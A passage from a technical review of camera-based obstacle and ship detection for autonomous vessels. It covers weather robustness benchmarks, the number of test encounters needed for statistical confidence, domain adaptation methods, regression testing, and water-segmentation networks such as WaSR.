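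Comparing a detector's scores across conditions can mislead when the ships differ too. Liang and colleagues' best detector scored 71.9 in normal conditions, 70.7 in glare, 65.5 in rain, and 72.9 in both fog and low light. The high scores in fog and low light more likely reflect easier ships in those images than harmless conditions. VMamba-T-FasterRCNN, run on images shrunk to 640 pixels, had an AP of only 3.7 on small ships, yet it scored 61.0 in low light and 42.8 in normal conditions. This suggests that the low-light images contain fewer small ships, although Liang and colleagues write that low light increases the proportion of small targets.

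People labelling images taken in fog can mark only the ships they can see, so a detector is not penalised for missing a ship the fog hides. A test in fog therefore needs ship positions from radar, AIS or a GPS receiver on a test boat. The results should also give scores by object size within each kind of weather, with the number of objects behind each score. WUTDet's low-light score is based on 578 images, and its score for normal conditions on 14,688.

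### What the MaCVi challenges add

In the yearly challenges of the Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi), outside teams compete on the same images, and the organisers break the results down by condition and object size. *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025* (Kiefer, Žust and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest on the LaRS benchmark for networks that label every pixel as water, sky or obstacle. The winner, WaterFormer, reached a mean IoU of 98.3% over the three labels but missed 12% of the individual obstacles, such as boats, buoys and swimmers. Water and sky fill most of each picture, so a swimmer a few pixels wide hardly affects the mean. In the contest for networks that run on a small onboard device, the winner had a mean IoU of 95.7% and missed about 32% of the obstacles.

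The 2026 results show the same pattern. The contest to outline and name each object was scored by panoptic quality, which multiplies a measure of how tightly the matched outlines fit by an F1 score. According to the 2026 report by Kiefer and colleagues, the winner scored 95.8 for water, sky and fixed obstacles and 37.7 for individual moving or floating objects. Detection rates were lowest for the smallest obstacles, which were also the most numerous.

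The evidence on weather and lighting is thinner. In 2025 the top methods held up well across most types of scene, but night, rain and fog each made up less than 5% of the scenes, and the methods' ranking was less consistent in those conditions. If the shares are the same among the 1,203 test images used in 2026, each of these conditions has at most about 60 images. In 2026 the top two entries beat PanSR, the organisers' stronger reference method, at night and under heavy reflections, although PanSR was ahead overall. Both entries build on DINOv3, a network pretrained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. The organisers plausibly credit that pretraining for the robustness, but the entries also differ from PanSR in other ways.

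None of this measures performance in a place held out of training. Jungbauer and colleagues rate LaRS as covering more than four areas, but the published results are broken down by type of scene, light, reflections and weather, not by area. The clearest sign of failure under new conditions comes from the 2026 contest on MULTIAQUA, where one entry's IoU on moving obstacles fell from 70.3 by day to 7.4 at night.

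Two features of the contests also make their scores a poor guide to how a detector will perform on a first visit to new waters. The winner of the 2026 thermal-camera track ran its detectors on the 381 unlabelled test images, treated the confident results as labels and trained on them. A ship's builder could do the same after recording in a new harbour, but the score would then describe a detector already trained on images of that harbour. The LaRS contests reuse the same benchmark every year and accept up to three entries a day, so teams can gradually fit their methods to it. Even so, the winning panoptic score fell slightly, from 53.9 in 2025 to 53.5 in 2026. A builder's own test set also becomes less reliable each time someone changes the detector after looking at the result, so it is worth keeping one harbour that nobody tests on until the end.

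### What synthetic images can stand in for

Bad weather is hard to record on demand, so researchers often add it to clear images by computer. In *Enhancing the dependability of autonomous surface vehicles through robustness benchmarking*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied 25 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the test images of three datasets. Fifteen come from ImageNet-C, a standard set of noise, blur, weather and compression effects. The other ten are rain, drops on the lens, sun glare, blocked views, five fixed pairs of effects and one random pair.

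They trained four families of fast detector on ordinary images and measured the share of its original score that each detector kept under each corruption. Suppose a detector has an mAP50 of 90 on clean images and 81, 72, 63, 54 and 45 at the five levels of a corruption. Those five scores average 63, so the detector keeps 63/90 = 70% of its original score. The table shows some results on SeaShips, a dataset of images from cameras on shore.

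| Corruption | YOLOv8n (smallest) | YOLOv8x (largest) | RT-DETR-R50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops on the lens | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Sun glare | 95.5% | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| Rain | 78.2% | 90.0% | 75.5% |
| Low contrast | 57.0% | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| Low contrast and drops on the lens | 40.5% | 52.4% | 67.9% |
| Frost and fog | 41.7% | 60.4% | 56.3% |
| Average of all 25 | 79.1% | 85.4% | 84.6% |

The smallest and largest YOLOv8 models both scored 99.3 on clean images, so a test on those images alone would not have shown a difference between them. The largest kept more of its score when the images were corrupted, but it processed 56 images per second, against 153 for the smallest on the same hardware. Pairs of effects lowered scores more than expected from each effect alone. YOLOv8n, the smallest model, kept 57.0% of its score under low contrast and 98.3% with lens drops. If the two effects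 were independent, it would have kept 56% under both, but it kept 40.5%. A builder who tests rain and dusk separately may therefore overestimate how well a detector works at dusk in the rain.

On the other two datasets, the corruptions ranked differently by how much they hurt detection. On images from Belgian waterways, YOLOv8n kept only 29.1% of its score under zoom blur, which resembles the smearing seen in a fast approach, compared with 62.3% on SeaShips. The Belgian figures rest on only 83 images for each of the 25 corruptions, or 2,075 in total.

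The clean and corrupted images show the same ships, so the corruption must have caused the drop in performance, and the existing labels still fit. The test is easy enough to repeat after every software update, and builders can use the results to decide which weather to record first.

Wang and colleagues simplify the effects they simulate. They draw rain as thin rectangles over the image, whereas real rain also obscures distant ships more than near ones. Their glare is a bright disc with four spikes, centred on the top edge of the object's box, with no path of glitter across the water. A detector that keeps 95.5% of its score under this glare may still miss a kayak in real glare. They cite studies of photographs and of aircraft detection in which gains on synthetic corruptions carried over to real conditions, and they acknowledge that the link still needs testing at sea.

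Corrupting an image does not change the shoreline, the types of vessel or the height of the camera either, and it adds no new objects. A good result is therefore evidence about degraded images of familiar waters, but it does not show how the detector would perform on a first visit to Bergen.

A simulator can raise the camera from 3 metres to 20, turn a kayak end-on, or put a swimmer in front of the bow at night without endangering anyone. Liang and colleagues describe SimuShips, a set of 9,471 simulated images, as a low-cost supplement to real data. Jungbauer and colleagues left purely synthetic datasets out of their survey because generated images usually don't match real ones well enough, but they were referring to images generated by neural networks, not by simulators.

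A builder can check how well a simulator matches reality by recreating a few dozen recorded encounters in it and comparing the distances at which the detector finds each object in the simulator and in the recordings. If the distances agree, the simulator is a reasonable guide to small variations on those encounters, such as a slightly higher camera or a lower sun. It remains a poor test for unknown objects, because it contains only what somebody thought to model.

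### How many encounters are enough

Objects such as swimmers and drifting logs turn up rarely, so the number of encounters limits what a test can prove. An encounter is one meeting between the ship and one object, and it is the natural unit to count. It counts as a success if the system reports the object steadily enough to act on while the ship can still avoid it, which for the Oslo ferry means before the distance falls to about 30 metres.

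If the true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of no miss in n encounters is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a detector misses nothing in n encounters, the 95% upper confidence limit p on its miss rate satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so p is about 3/n. Sixty encounters without a miss therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 5%. The exact calculation gives 59 encounters for 5% and 299 for 1%.

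A test can still succeed after a miss, but only with more encounters. The table shows how many the builder needs if the system misses none, one or two objects.

| Miss rate to rule out | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The row depends on the acceptance threshold that the builder agrees with the classification society. The column affects how often a good detector passes. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of passing the shortest test, 59 encounters without a miss, but about an 87% chance of passing with 124 encounters and two misses allowed. The builder has to fix the number of encounters and the allowed misses before testing starts. If the builder adds encounters after each miss until the detector passes, the 95% confidence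 level no longer holds.

Frames are no substitute for encounters, because results from successive frames are not independent, as with the log that a detector keeps taking for a wave. At 25 frames per second, 300 frames of one kayak last only 12 seconds. Survey statisticians have a formula for such repeated measurements. If there are n frames in all, m from each encounter, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same encounter, the frames are worth about

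n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 300 frames of one kayak with ρ = 0.9, this comes to 1.1. Even with ρ = 0.1 it is less than 10. A builder who counted frames would report a miss rate below 1%. One encounter without a miss gives an upper bound of 95%, which rules out almost nothing.

Encounters staged by a builder have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose ten volunteers each paddle past the ferry six times and the system detects them every time. If the sixty encounters were independent, the upper bound on the miss rate would be about 5%. But if results for the same paddler have a correlation of 0.3, the sixty encounters provide only as much information as 24 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 12%. Adding paddlers with different boats and clothing lowers the bound more than adding passes by the same paddlers.

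Each condition also needs its own count. Fifty-nine encounters at noon don't show how the detector performs at dusk, so a 5% bound in each of five conditions takes 295 encounters. A builder who can't run that many can test the hardest condition fully and narrow the ODD for the rest. False alarms need counting over the same recordings, since a detector could avoid missing swimmers by marking every wave.

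By the same calculation, if the system passes its test in five new harbours out of five, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar harbours where it would fail is still 45%. The system would have to pass in 29 harbours without a failure to bring that bound below 10%. Few projects have recordings from 29 harbours, so it is more realistic to name the permitted waters in the ODD and test in each of them before the ship sails there.

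## Adapting a detector to new waters

If a detector does badly in one harbour, the builder can leave that harbour out of the ODD. If the ship has to sail there, the detector has to change. The options below are listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive, including the cost of labelling, engineering and retesting.

| Method | What it needs from the new waters | Where the work lies |
|---|---|---|
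| Augmentation | Nothing | Changing the training settings |
| More varied training data | Nothing | Finding datasets and reconciling their labels |
| Cheap labels | A few hundred images or more | Drawing boxes and lines |
| Self-training | Unlabelled images | Checking labels that a network produced |
| Adversarial alignment | Unlabelled images | Training and tuning a second network |
| Synthetic images | Ideally a few real images | Building or adapting a generator |
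| Updating during use | The live camera stream | Keeping a changing network safe |

### Augmentation and more varied data

Augmentation trains the detector on altered copies of images the builder already has. The usual alterations brighten, blur, flip or slightly rotate the picture. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews several others. Mosaic tiles several images into a grid and crops a picture out of it, so a ferry no longer always appears in front of the same breakwater. Another method multiplies the average and spread of each feature map inside the network by random factors around one. This imitates a change of light or camera and suits a builder whose recordings all come from one place.

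The gains from ordinary augmentation can be small. Zhang, Armin and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Driven and Diversity-Aware Sample Expansion for Robust Marine Obstacle Segmentation*, trained three networks on MaSTr1325, a set of 1,325 images from a small unmanned boat, and tested them on the MODS benchmark. Augmentation raised the networks' F1 scores from 92.2 to 92.7, from 85.3 to 87.0 and from 94.3 to 95.7. Like the corruptions used in testing, it adds no new objects to the images.

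More varied recordings can also remove shortcuts. *Hull First, Wake Second* (2026) describes vessel detectors that rely on the wake, but a drifting boat has no wake and a slow kayak hardly any. Its remedy is to label hulls, wakes and wake-like patterns separately, so that the detector can use a wake as evidence without relying mainly on it. Recording moored and drifting boats should weaken the same shortcut.

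Merging public datasets is difficult because their label lists differ. If one dataset has a kayak class and another doesn't, the kayaks in the second count as background, which contradicts the labels in the first.

### Training for the loss of a sensor: MULTIAQUA

A builder with several sensors can also augment the training data by blanking out one of them. For *MULTIAQUA*, Muhovič and Perš (2025) recorded 3,293 frames with cameras, lidar and radar on a river, a lake and the Adriatic coast in Slovenia. They trained networks on daytime colour images, thermal images and lidar to label each pixel as water, sky, static obstacle or dynamic obstacle, the last of which covers boats, swimmers, buoys and anything else surrounded by water. They tested the networks on 200 frames from one night on the river.

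CMNeXt, an existing multi-sensor network, did badly at night even though the thermal camera and the lidar still worked. The colour image had been good enough by day, so the network learned in training to make little use of the other two sensors. When Muhovič and Perš removed the colour image from the night test, the network's IoU on dynamic obstacles was zero.

They changed the training in two ways. In the double forward pass, every example goes through the network twice, once complete and once with the colour image set to zero, and the network has to label the scene correctly both times. They also added two decoder heads, the last part of the network, which turns features into labels. One head receives only the colour features and the other only the thermal and lidar features, so each branch has to learn to label the scene alone. The finished system doesn't use the extra heads.

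| CMNeXt version | Mean IoU, day | Mean IoU, night | Dynamic obstacles, night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 94.3 | 38.2 | 11.9 |
| Three sensors, ordinary training | 88.8 | 50.5 | 10.9 |
| With extra heads | 90.0 | 50.1 | 11.1 |
| With double pass | 93.0 | 72.2 | 32.7 |
| With both | 93.6 | 74.3 | 37.3 |

Most of the gain came from the double pass, but its effect varied with the network. It raised the obstacle score of a second network, StitchFusion, from 15.0 to 36.9 but lowered its daytime score by almost four points. It raised the obstacle score of a third, MMSFormer, only from 10.4 to 13.4. On DeLiVER, a set of synthetic street scenes, the double pass lowered CMNeXt's overall score from 47.1 to 42.8 but raised it in fog and at night. A builder may therefore gain robustness but lose some accuracy in good conditions.

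The night scores are probably somewhat too high. The annotators labelled the night frames from the thermal images, so any obstacle that didn't show up in those images is missing from the labels too. Muhovič and Perš also kept whichever version of each model did best on "the corresponding validation or test subset", which may mean they chose it using the night frames. The dataset defines splits that hold out the lake and the coast, but the published experiments on it use only the day-night split. Those experiments test the networks in darkness on a familiar river, and give little indication of how the networks would do in new waters.

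Kiefer and colleagues report that the winner of the 2026 challenge on the same data reached a mean IoU of 70.9 at night. The other two entries both got 37.6, about the same as the colour-only network above. The winner and the runner-up both started from large pretrained models, so pretraining alone did not solve the problem.

### Rough labels: the scaffolding learning regime

Labelling some images from the new waters is often the most reliable way to adapt a detector. *Visual Trajectory Prediction of Vessels for Inland Navigation* (2025) found that off-the-shelf detectors made many false detections on inland waterways, and concluded that they needed training on inland images. A couple of hundred images can be enough for a single place, as with the marina detector in *Frame-to-Panorama Localization and Context-Aware Sampling for Scene-Specific Ship Detection*.

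Boxes are quick to draw, but a network that separates water from obstacles normally needs a label for every pixel, which takes about 20 minutes per image. In *Learning with Weak Annotations for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection*, Žust and Kristan (2022) cut this to about one minute with a method they called the scaffolding learning regime. At that rate, labelling the 1,325 images of MaSTr1325 takes 22 hours instead of 442.

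The annotator draws a line along the water's edge and a box around each floating object, and the boat's motion sensor gives the position of the horizon. Simple rules then determine the labels of many pixels. Water cannot lie above the horizon or the water's edge. Sky cannot lie below either, and below the water's edge an obstacle can only lie inside a box, so any pixel there outside every box must be water. A pixel inside a box may be hull or the water around it, so the rules leave it unlabeled. The network first trains on the labeled pixels, with extra rules for the boxes, for example that an obstacle's outline must reach all four sides of its box.

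The second step estimates labels for the open pixels. The method averages the network's features over the water, the sky, the fixed obstacles and each boxed object, and compares every open pixel with these averages. It scales the similarities by 20 and applies a softmax. A pixel inside a box with a similarity of 0.9 to water and 0.8 to the boxed object is labelled about 88% water and 12% obstacle. In the third step, the network trains again on the completed labels, with the estimated pixels given half weight.

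On MODS, the water-segmentation network WaSR reached an F1 of 94.9 with this training and 93.5 with full pixel labels. Within 15 metres of the boat, the scores were 93.7 and 88.6. DeepLabV3, a general-purpose network, scored 90.3 in that zone with this training and 31.3 with full labels. The improvement came from fewer false alarms. DeepLabV3's precision rose from 18.6 to 85.5, but its recall fell from 98.4 to 95.5, so it missed almost three times as many obstacles close to the boat. That is probably still a good trade, since a boat that stops for every reflection is useless, but a builder would want to know which additional obstacles the network missed.

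Žust and Kristan also tried using the same labelling time to fully label 5% of the images. This gave an F1 of 83.8, or 90.1 with a method that also learned from the remaining unlabelled images. Rough labels on many images gave better results than full labels on a few.

The test in other waters used a Singapore dataset, filmed mostly from shore. Without any training on Singapore images, WaSR scored 75.8 when trained on full labels from elsewhere and 80.9 when trained on rough ones. Further training on rough labels from Singapore raised the score to 90.7, although the precision and recall published with it imply about 88.

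They then collected photographs from various cameras, choosing ones unlike anything in the training set. The network had trained only on daytime images of open coastal sea, but it coped with some night scenes and with rivers and narrow canals. It missed part of a surfboard, marked objects lying under shallow water as obstacles, and sometimes marked sky where there was none. Žust and Kristan judged these results by eye and give no score, so the examples don't show how often the network succeeds.

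Several winners of recent maritime contests have built on large pretrained networks instead. WaterFormer, as Kiefer and colleagues describe it, keeps the pretrained network DINOv2 frozen and trains only small added parts, but it processes just 1.7 images per second on a desktop graphics card. Labelling also takes less manual work now. *Field Testing of a Stochastic Planner for ASV Navigation Using Satellite Images* (2023) used the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general network that outlines objects, to automatically produce the water labels for a small boat's network.

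### Self-training and the objects it erases

Self-training needs only unlabelled recordings. The builder runs the current detector on them, keeps the high-confidence boxes, and trains the detector on these pseudo-labels as if a person had drawn them. *Aerial Maritime Vessel Detection and Identification* (2025) added 1,764 images from Abu Dhabi to the training data for a drone's detector in this way, with labels from a model trained on other datasets.

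The method can teach a detector to ignore the objects it already misses. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adapt, Label, Distill* that an object whose pseudo-label falls below the threshold stays in the picture without a label, and training can then treat its region as background. The kayak that scored 0.24 as a boat, with raw scores of 3 for background and 2 for boat, gets no label. Training then pushes the background score up and the boat score down. If each moves by half a point, the probability of boat falls to 0.11, and the next round is even less likely to label it.

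Suppose the detector finds 400 of 1,000 kayaks in the new harbour. The pseudo-labels then mark 400 kayaks correctly, and up to 600 unlabelled ones teach the detector to treat a kayak as water. Ferries are easy to find, so they get plenty of good labels, and the overall score may well rise even if the detector gets worse at finding kayaks. Confident mistakes, such as a floating dock marked as a boat, also get into the labels.

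As a remedy, *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) proposes using a separate model to label images, so that the detector's own errors don't feed back into its training. Yang and colleagues used SAM 3, a newer version of SAM that also accepts text prompts, as the labeller. They adapted it on the roughly 5% of images that people had labelled, used it to label the rest, and trained a small YOLOv11m detector on the result. The table gives AP50–95 for three of their six datasets.

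| Images | YOLOv11m, the labelled 5% only | SAM 3 after adaptation | YOLOv11m, with SAM 3's labels | YOLOv11m, all labels by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste sorting | 30.8 | 58.8 | 51.6 | 54.1 |
| Floating waste | 36.4 | 41.1 | 40.0 | 50.3 |
| Medical X-rays | 73.0 | 67.5 | 69.8 | 77.1 |

On the X-rays, the labeller was worse than the small detector had been on its own, and its labels made the detector worse. A builder can check for this in advance by scoring both on a few labelled images from the new harbour.

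Yang and colleagues also kept uncertain boxes but gave them no weight in training, so the detector learns neither that the object is a boat nor that it is background. On the waste-sorting images, this and weighting the other labels by confidence together added 1.6 points, whereas adapting SAM 3 had added 16. Neither weighting method helps when the labeller draws no box around an object, so someone has to check a sample of the images for unmarked kayaks and swimmers, ideally with radar or lidar as a guide.

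### Aligning features between waters

Adversarial alignment adds a second network, trained to predict from the detector's features which waters an image came from. The detector learns to find ships in the labelled images while producing features that make this prediction fail. If this works, the features contain little information about the location, and what the detector learned in the old harbour should also apply in the new waters.

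The gains for detectors have been limited. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite research that attributes this to the background, since objects take up only a small part of each image. A kayak 55 pixels long and 10 high covers less than 0.01% of an image of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, so matching whole images mostly means matching water and sky. Matching the features of individual objects would be better, but requires locating them in unlabelled images. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* describes this problem as circular, because alignment and good pseudo-labels each depend on the other.

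Alignment can also do damage if the traffic differs. If only the new harbour has kayaks, the easiest way to match the two sets of features may be to make kayaks resemble something from the old harbour, such as buoys. Matching the images themselves can also make results worse. Žust and Kristan tried Fourier domain adaptation, which gives the training images the overall look of images from the new waters, and their Singapore score fell from 75.8 to 56.2.

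### Synthetic training images

Synthetic images come with labels because whoever generates a scene places the boats. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that variety in such images often helps more than realism, and that adding a few real images can improve a detector substantially. They suggest that real images may correct shortcuts the detector learns from artefacts of the generator.

The maritime evidence for training on generated images is mixed. Zhang and colleagues generated new images from the label maps of MaSTr1325, using text descriptions to vary the sky and water. Their best generated images gave F1 scores of 86.2 and 95.6 on two networks, against 87.0 and 95.7 with ordinary augmentation. For the third network they report 92.1 against 92.7, but their published precision and recall imply 94.0 rather than 92.1, so the generated images may have helped there. Images made from existing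 label maps show the same obstacles in the same places, so a builder whose training data lacks kayaks needs a generator that can insert them.

### Updating the network at sea

A network can also adapt while the ship sails. Some methods adjust only its normalisation layers, which rescale feature maps. *On the Road to Online Adaptation for Semantic Image Segmentation* (2022) tests variants that blend the statistics of incoming images with those from training, or tune these layers to make predictions more certain. Tuning for certainty can cause the same harm as self-training. If the kayak's most likely class is background, at 0.64, the tuning raises that probability and the network misses the kayak.

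Labels are safer when they come from an independent cue. *Online Self-Supervised Thermal Water Segmentation for Aerial Vehicles* (2023) derives them from the texture and motion of the water and the position of the horizon, but it does this for a drone near the shore rather than a ship.

The other danger is catastrophic forgetting, which *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) defines as the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier learning rapidly and drastically when they learn something new. A network updated on a week of foggy images might do worse in sunshine. *Semantic Image Segmentation* (2023) surveys remedies such as mixing the original labelled images into each update. In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) built a framework for the US Navy that detects when a learning system no longer performs safely, but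 they validated it only in simulations of image classification.

A network that changes at sea is no longer the one the builder tested or the classification society approved. For most ships it is more realistic to record data at sea, retrain ashore and test the new version before installing it.

### The regression test

Even an update made ashore can improve a detector in one port and worsen it in another. Training only on images from the new port can make the detector forget what it learned elsewhere. Labels can also teach the detector something that is true in only one place, so one that has learned to ignore a floating dock in one harbour may ignore a moored barge in the next. Including the old images in training helps but does not guarantee that the detector will avoid new errors. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) found that models retrained on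 old and new data together still got many examples wrong that the previous model had got right.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these cases negative flips and measures their share of all N test examples:

negative flip rate = (number that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong) / N

For a ship's detector, the test examples should be encounters. The builder keeps a fixed set of encounters from every permitted port, never trains on it, and runs both versions of the detector on it at the thresholds they use at sea. The set might hold 200 encounters from each of two ports.

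| | Old version finds | Lost by the update | Gained by the update | New version finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New port | 150 | 5 | 35 | 180 |
| Old port | 190 | 16 | 4 | 178 |
| Both | 340 | 21 | 39 | 358 |

The combined score rises from 85% to 89.5%, so the update would pass a test based on that score. In the old port, however, the negative flip rate is 8% and the miss rate has risen from 5% to 11%.

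The builder can test whether chance explains this using only the 20 encounters in the old port whose result changed. If the update made no difference there, each change would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The chance of at least 16 losses in 20 would then be about 0.6%, so the update almost certainly did harm. With three losses and one gain, the same calculation gives 31%, so chance could easily explain the result. Even then, if one of the three losses was a swimmer, somebody should look at the recording.

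The count should also be separate for each condition and type of object, because a loss in one group can easily go unnoticed in a port's total. The seabed detector that Wille and colleagues tested, for example, had an mAP50 of 86.8 overall but only 74.2 on images with plain backgrounds.

If the update fails, the builder can add more images from the old port and retrain, or average the weights of the old and new versions and test the result. For a ship that visits few ports, it is simpler to keep the old version for the old port and use the new one only in the new port, switching by position. Each version then needs its own tests, and the ship needs a rule for which version to use between the ports.

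## Detecting obstacles without naming them

A detector retrained for a new port still has a fixed list of classes. In class-free obstacle detection, the builder instead trains a network to recognise water, and the system treats everything else on the water as an obstacle. The training images then don't need to show every object that might float past, and the builder can record plenty of water in the places covered by the ODD.

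The usual tool is semantic segmentation, which labels each pixel as water, sky or obstacle. The obstacle label also covers piers and shorelines, which most object detectors do not mark.

Distribution shift remains a problem because water also looks different from place to place. Žust, Perš and Kristan (2023), in *LaRS*, trained the network KNet on several datasets and tested each version on images of lakes, rivers and seas. KNet had a precision of 67.6 and a recall of 80.4 after training on their own varied images, but 28.2 and 69.9 after training on the coastal images of MaSTr1325. Unfamiliar water mainly caused false alarms, which are the safer kind of error, but the network also missed another tenth of the obstacles.

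### From three bands of colour to WaSR

The 2015 method of Kristan and colleagues needed almost no training data. In pictures from a small boat, water usually fills the bottom, sky the top, and land, moored boats or haze the band between. The method shrinks each frame to 50 by 50 pixels and describes every pixel by five numbers: its column, its row and three colour values. It models the three bands as Gaussians, bell-shaped clouds of probability in this five-dimensional space, and adds a uniform component for pixels that fit none of them. The probability of pixel y_i is

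p(y_i) = Σ_k π_ik × φ_k(y_i) + π_i4 × 1/2,500

where φ_k is the density of cloud k (1 to 3), π_ik is the share expected for that cloud at pixel i, and 1/2,500 is the constant density of the uniform component.

Suppose that in the middle of the water the expected share is 0.9 for the water cloud and 0.01 for the uniform component. A pixel on an orange buoy fits the water cloud badly, with a density of perhaps 0.000001. The score is then 0.0000009 for water and 0.000004 for the uniform component, about four times as much, so the method classes the pixel as something other than water without needing an example of a buoy.

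To fit the clouds, the method assigns each pixel to the components in proportion to their scores, re-estimates the clouds from those pixels, and repeats both steps about three times per frame. It starts from the previous frame's result and smooths the labels of neighbouring pixels. It then keeps the largest connected patch of water and reports every hole in it as a possible obstacle. The whole process took about 14 milliseconds per frame on a desktop computer.

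On ten videos from the port of Koper in Slovenia, the method had a precision of 88.5% and a recall of 77.2%. These figures mostly cover obstacles close to the boat, because the evaluation left out small obstacles within 24 pixels of the water's edge. The camera was only about 0.7 metres above the water, so when the boat faced open water, everything beyond about 18 metres fell inside that margin.

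A simple colour model performs poorly when there are reflections or the boat rolls. *Stereo obstacle detection for unmanned surface vehicles by IMU-assisted semantic segmentation* (2018) therefore used the boat's motion sensor, or IMU, to locate the horizon in each image, and a second camera to check possible obstacles. In scenes with sun glitter, the second-camera check raised the F-score by 76.5%.

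*A water-obstacle separation and refinement network for unmanned surface vehicles* (Bovcon and Kristan, January 2020) replaced the colour model with a deep network called WaSR. Its encoder turns the image into feature maps, and its decoder turns these into pixel labels. The motion sensor supplies a mask with ones below the horizon and zeros above it, and the decoder learns how much weight to give this mask. In *eWaSR* (2023), a version for small onboard computers, the mask got more weight when fog, bad weather or glare hid the horizon.

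WaSR also has a training loss that pushes the features of water and obstacles apart. Glitter, ripples and mirrored trees should all produce similar features, and a boat should produce different ones. For each feature channel c, let μ_c be the average value over the water pixels. The loss is

L = average over channels of [mean of (x − μ_c)² over water pixels / mean of (x − μ_c)² over obstacle pixels]

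where x is a pixel's value in that channel. Take one channel with values of 1, 2 and 3 on water, so that μ_c is 2 and the upper mean is 0.67. If two obstacle pixels have values of 3 and 4, the lower mean is 2.5 and the loss is 0.27. If training moves them to 6 and 8, the lower mean is 26 and the loss drops to 0.03.

Bovcon and Kristan trained WaSR on MaSTr1325 and tested it on 28 sequences from another dataset, Modd2. The table also shows BiSeNet, the best of the general networks they compared.

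| Network | Found | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaSR | 6,166 | 151 | 679 | 93.7 |
| WaSR without the separation loss | 4,149 | 2,168 | 710 | 74.2 |
| WaSR without the horizon mask | 5,943 | 374 | 296 | 94.7 |
| BiSeNet | 5,699 | 618 | 1,894 | 81.9 |

The separation loss made a much larger difference than the horizon mask. Bovcon and Kristan conclude that both improve the network, but F1 was slightly higher without the mask. The mask more than halved the misses but more than doubled the false alarms. That is probably a good trade-off for a ship, since missing a swimmer is worse than raising a false alarm.

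### Several frames, then general networks

A single picture often doesn't show whether a dark shape is a post or the reflection of one. Video makes the difference clearer, because ripples distort the reflection but not the post. Žust and Kristan (2022) used this in WaSR-T, which they describe in *Temporal Context for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection*. The network keeps the feature maps of the previous five frames in memory and applies a filter that covers a 3-by-3 neighbourhood across those frames and the current one, so it can learn how the texture at each spot changes. On the MODS benchmark, F1 rose from 93.5 to 94.4, while speed fell from 15 frames per second to about 10. The motion sensor no longer helped, so they left it out.

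WaSR lost its lead on LaRS, which includes many deliberately difficult scenes. It scored an F1 of 61.6, and WaSR-T, which uses several frames, scored 62.1. KNet and SegFormer, general-purpose networks built on transformers, scored 73.4 and 70.0. Žust and colleagues suspect that the larger and more varied training set reduced the advantage of using several frames, although WaSR-T still did better than the single-frame networks at night.

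Scores have risen since then. Kiefer and colleagues report that the best entry in the previous workshop's contest reached 79.9 and that WaterFormer, the 2025 winner, reached 84.7. WaterFormer learned fixed and moving obstacles as separate labels and merged them afterwards. The organisers think this probably explains much of its success. The 2026 workshop ran this three-label contest only for small onboard devices. According to Kiefer and colleagues, the winner, DSOS-Net, scored 66.0, slightly less than the previous year's 67.1.

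| Year | Method | Main change | Test | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Graphical model | Fits three bands to each frame | Modd | 81.9 |
| 2020 | WaSR | Deep features, horizon mask, separation loss | Modd2 | 93.7 |
| 2022 | WaSR-T | Five earlier frames | MODS | 94.4 |
| 2023 | KNet | General transformer network | LaRS | 73.4 |
| 2025 | WaterFormer | Large pretrained network | LaRS | 84.7 |
| 2026 | DSOS-Net | At least 30 images per second on a small device | LaRS | 66.0 |

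Only scores from the same test set are comparable. The drop from 94.4 to 73.4 reflects harder images and stricter counting, not worse networks.

More accurate networks are still slower. KNet processed 4.2 images per second on a graphics card that processed 16.5 with WaSR. A slow ship can tolerate the lower rate. At 5 knots, the Oslo ferry would move about 1.5 metres between images even at WaterFormer's 1.7 images per second, provided that it has room and power for a desktop graphics card.

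### From a mask to a bearing and a range

A planner needs each obstacle's position, which must be computed from the pixel mask. The system groups touching obstacle pixels inside the water into blobs and finds the lowest point of each blob, where the object meets the water. Three formulas convert that point into a position, assuming flat water and a lens without distortion.

f = W / (2 × tan(θ/2))

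bearing = arctan((u − W/2) / f)

range = h × f / n

Here W is the image width in pixels, θ the horizontal viewing angle, f the focal length in pixels, u the column of the point, h the camera's height above the water, and n the number of rows between the point and a level line of sight. The motion sensor supplies that level line.

If the Oslo ferry has the same camera as before, with an image 3,840 pixels wide and a 60-degree view, mounted 3 metres above the water, f is about 3,326 pixels. A kayak at column 2,500 lies 9.9 degrees to the right of the camera's axis. If its waterline is 50 rows below the level line, the range is 3 × 3,326 / 50, or about 200 metres.

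The bearing is reliable, but the range depends on a precise level line. An error of one row changes the calculated range by only about 4 metres. An error of half a degree in the ferry's pitch shifts the level line by 29 rows, and the calculated range could be anything from 126 to about 475 metres. Averaging over several seconds helps, as does a higher camera, because it puts more rows between the level line and the kayak.

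Some networks learn to estimate distance directly. In the 2025 contest that Kiefer and colleagues describe, entrants detected buoys and estimated their distance. The two best entries had average errors of 51 and 54 metres, and relative errors of about 15%. Such a network may rely partly on the usual size of a buoy. It has no usual size to use for an unfamiliar object, so the waterline is the safer cue.

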